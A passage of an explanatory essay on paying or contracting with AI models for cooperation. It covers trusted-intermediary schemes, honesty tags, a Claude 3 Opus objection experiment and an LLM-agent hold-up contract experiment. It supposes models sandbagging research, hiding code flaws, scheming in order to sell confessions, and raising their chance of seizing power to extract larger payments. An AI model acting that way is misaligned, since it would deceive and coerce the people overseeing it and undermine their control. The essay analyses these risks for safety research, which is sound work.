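2. The developer signs a separate contract with each of them. They agree to recommend publicly that AI models work for the developer. The developer agrees to pay them if the model proves safe and useful and its plans for the money are acceptable.
3. Each person promises the model to spend the payment as it asks.
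4. If the developer does not pay, they can sue it and use any settlement in the same way.

Courts already enforce contracts like the one between the developer and each trusted person, but they would not enforce the trusted person's promise to the model. Dividing the money among several people reduces the risk that the model gets nothing. If each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of breaking their promise, the model would receive 90% of the money on average and would almost certainly get some of it.

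The scheme has the same weakness as the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which is that the beneficiary is not a party to the agreement. The developer and a trusted person could cancel their contract and share the savings, and the model could not stop them. The model's protection therefore depends mainly on choosing honest people.

### What each side can believe and check

Even an honest developer may struggle to convince a model that an offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that models are very vulnerable because people have so much control over them. Developers also test models in invented situations, so a model may mistake a genuine offer for another test.

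Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposed remedy, a formal honesty policy. The developer would attach a special tag to real offers and compensate models that it had deceived in safety tests. The tag would be useful only if the developer never attached it to a lie, which would rule out some tests. Models with unrestricted internet access could check more for themselves but would be harder for people to monitor.

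Distrust makes a deal more expensive. In the earlier example, if each model assigns only a 50% chance to people paying, the payment needed for a deal rises from 50 to 100 for the model that values every unit equally, and from 2.5 to 10 for the cautious one. Training a model to avoid risk therefore lowers its price, but makes the premium for a distrusted buyer proportionally larger.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried a deal with the model Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to take Claude's objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment suggests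 that models respond to offers, but not that paying them helps.

People also have to check that the model does what it agreed to do. A model could hold back its best research, and the developer might not find out for years. Compensating the model later gives people more time to check, but the model then has to rely on a promise that new managers or a new government could break. A company cannot commit future governments to give an AI a share of the world's resources. The model's goals might also change when the developer retrains it, so it may be unable to guarantee its later behaviour.

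Both sides can avoid many of these problems by preferring deals they can complete and check soon. For example, a model could reveal a flaw it had hidden in some code. Engineers could confirm the flaw that day, and the developer could immediately make a donation it could not take back. Neither side would have to predict what the other would want in ten years. Russia and Ukraine similarly reduced their need for trust by exchanging nuclear fuel for warheads in stages.

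Quick deals cannot secure a model's lasting restraint, which may be what people want most. But evidence from these deals could help people build better safeguards, which would remain useful even if the model later stopped cooperating.

### A hold-up experiment with AI agents

In October 2026, Yao, Ye and colleagues tested whether contracts that protect investment between people also protect it between AI agents. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, they adapted the laboratory game that Hoppe and Schmitz had used with people. Their main agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and they told each one to maximise the profit of the firm it represented.

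A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Adapting it creates a net gain of $4,000. Nobody else wants the product, and no court can verify the work. In the games with an option, the buyer may purchase the product for $15,000 after seeing whether the seller adapted it. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer can instead let it lapse and make a single lower offer, which the seller must accept or reject.

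The 1,440 main games covered 96 business scenarios, five contract types and three pairings of the two models. The table shows how often the seller invested.

| Contract | Pairs of people | Pairs of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| $15,000 as a non-binding reference price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% (buyers refused to sign) |
| Renegotiable option at $15,000 | 67.2% | 0% |
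| Option at $15,000 with no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |

The agents did what standard theory predicts. Under the renegotiable option, sellers did not spend the $8,000 because they expected the buyer to offer almost nothing once they had. Yao and colleagues checked this expectation by asking new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product, and none offered more than $1,000. They also asked 768 seller agents to respond to a low offer after investing. All of them accepted, although Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that people might hold out for a better price.

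Results barely changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit, described the rules in ordinary language or added DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Across these versions, only two of 5,194 sellers invested without a binding option. When new option prices made investing unprofitable, 184 of 185 sellers declined to invest, and when sellers could set the price themselves, they all invested without a contract. This suggests that the agents were not simply following a rule that options protect investment.

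The figures for people come from a separate study with different incentives, so the comparison is not exact. But the experiment is good evidence that people writing contracts for AI agents should not rely on a sense of fairness to protect them. The contract should leave the other side no profitable way around any term that matters.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how a capable model with goals of its own would behave. The agents were trying to earn money for invented firms, and each deal happened once, so they had no reputation or future trade to protect. They also had to follow the rules of the game, so they could not deceive their partners, interfere with enforcement or refuse to be shut down, as a misaligned model might. Yao and colleagues therefore could not test whether a model would keep a promise it was strong enough to break.

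### Rewarding threats

Critics worry that these deals would teach models to make threats. One commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* feared that the idea would make blackmail more credible, and that the models best at manipulating people would receive the most.

The price of a deal can give a model an incentive to increase its chance of seizing power, even if it never makes a threat. In the earlier example, a model that valued every unit equally wanted 50 units to give up a 5% chance of seizing power. If it could raise that chance to 10%, it could ask for 100. Ordinary trade is safer in this respect because people pay for something useful. Salib and Goldstein's small contracts are mostly ordinary trade.

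Payments for confessions have a similar problem. Transformer warns that if a developer offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme more and keep the evidence to sell. The developer could limit payments to misconduct that happened before the announcement, but a model that expected another amnesty would still have a reason to misbehave.

### Models without stable goals

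Current models may not have goals that last long enough for a deal. A model can behave differently when someone rewords a request, and many copies of it can run at once without sharing memories. Transformer asks whether a promise made by one copy would bind the others.

Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that models only need to "act like they're able to make deals". That standard is reasonable for a small exchange. If one copy of a model reveals a real flaw in return for a donation, people have gained something whether or not it wanted the donation in any deeper sense, so unstable goals are only a weak objection to buying evidence this way. They are a strong objection to relying on a long-term promise, such as a promise not to seize power, which nearly every copy would have to keep.

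### When one side can take what it wants

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade cannot restrain an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and no longer needed anything from them. Their proposal might help a model reach that point, since the model could use its earnings to buy computing power or influence. To prevent this, they would forbid models to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also have people maintain defences, such as a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

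They argue that the rights are still worth the risk, because a moderately powerful model without them would probably attack anyway. This argument relies heavily on their assumption that both sides start in a game where attacking is always the better choice. If people could keep such a model under control, giving it money and legal protection would add danger for little benefit.

Like a developer's promises to its researchers, the agreement would unravel if either side could foresee the last trade. If people knew when a model would stop depending on them, they would have a reason to attack it first.

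People may also have little time to bargain. They can control a weak model without a deal, and a very strong one may refuse anything they can offer. If AI improves in sudden jumps, a single new model could take a developer from the first situation to the second. The developer would therefore do better to bargain for evidence and finished work from today's models, which it can keep, than to rely on their promises about how they will act once they are stronger.
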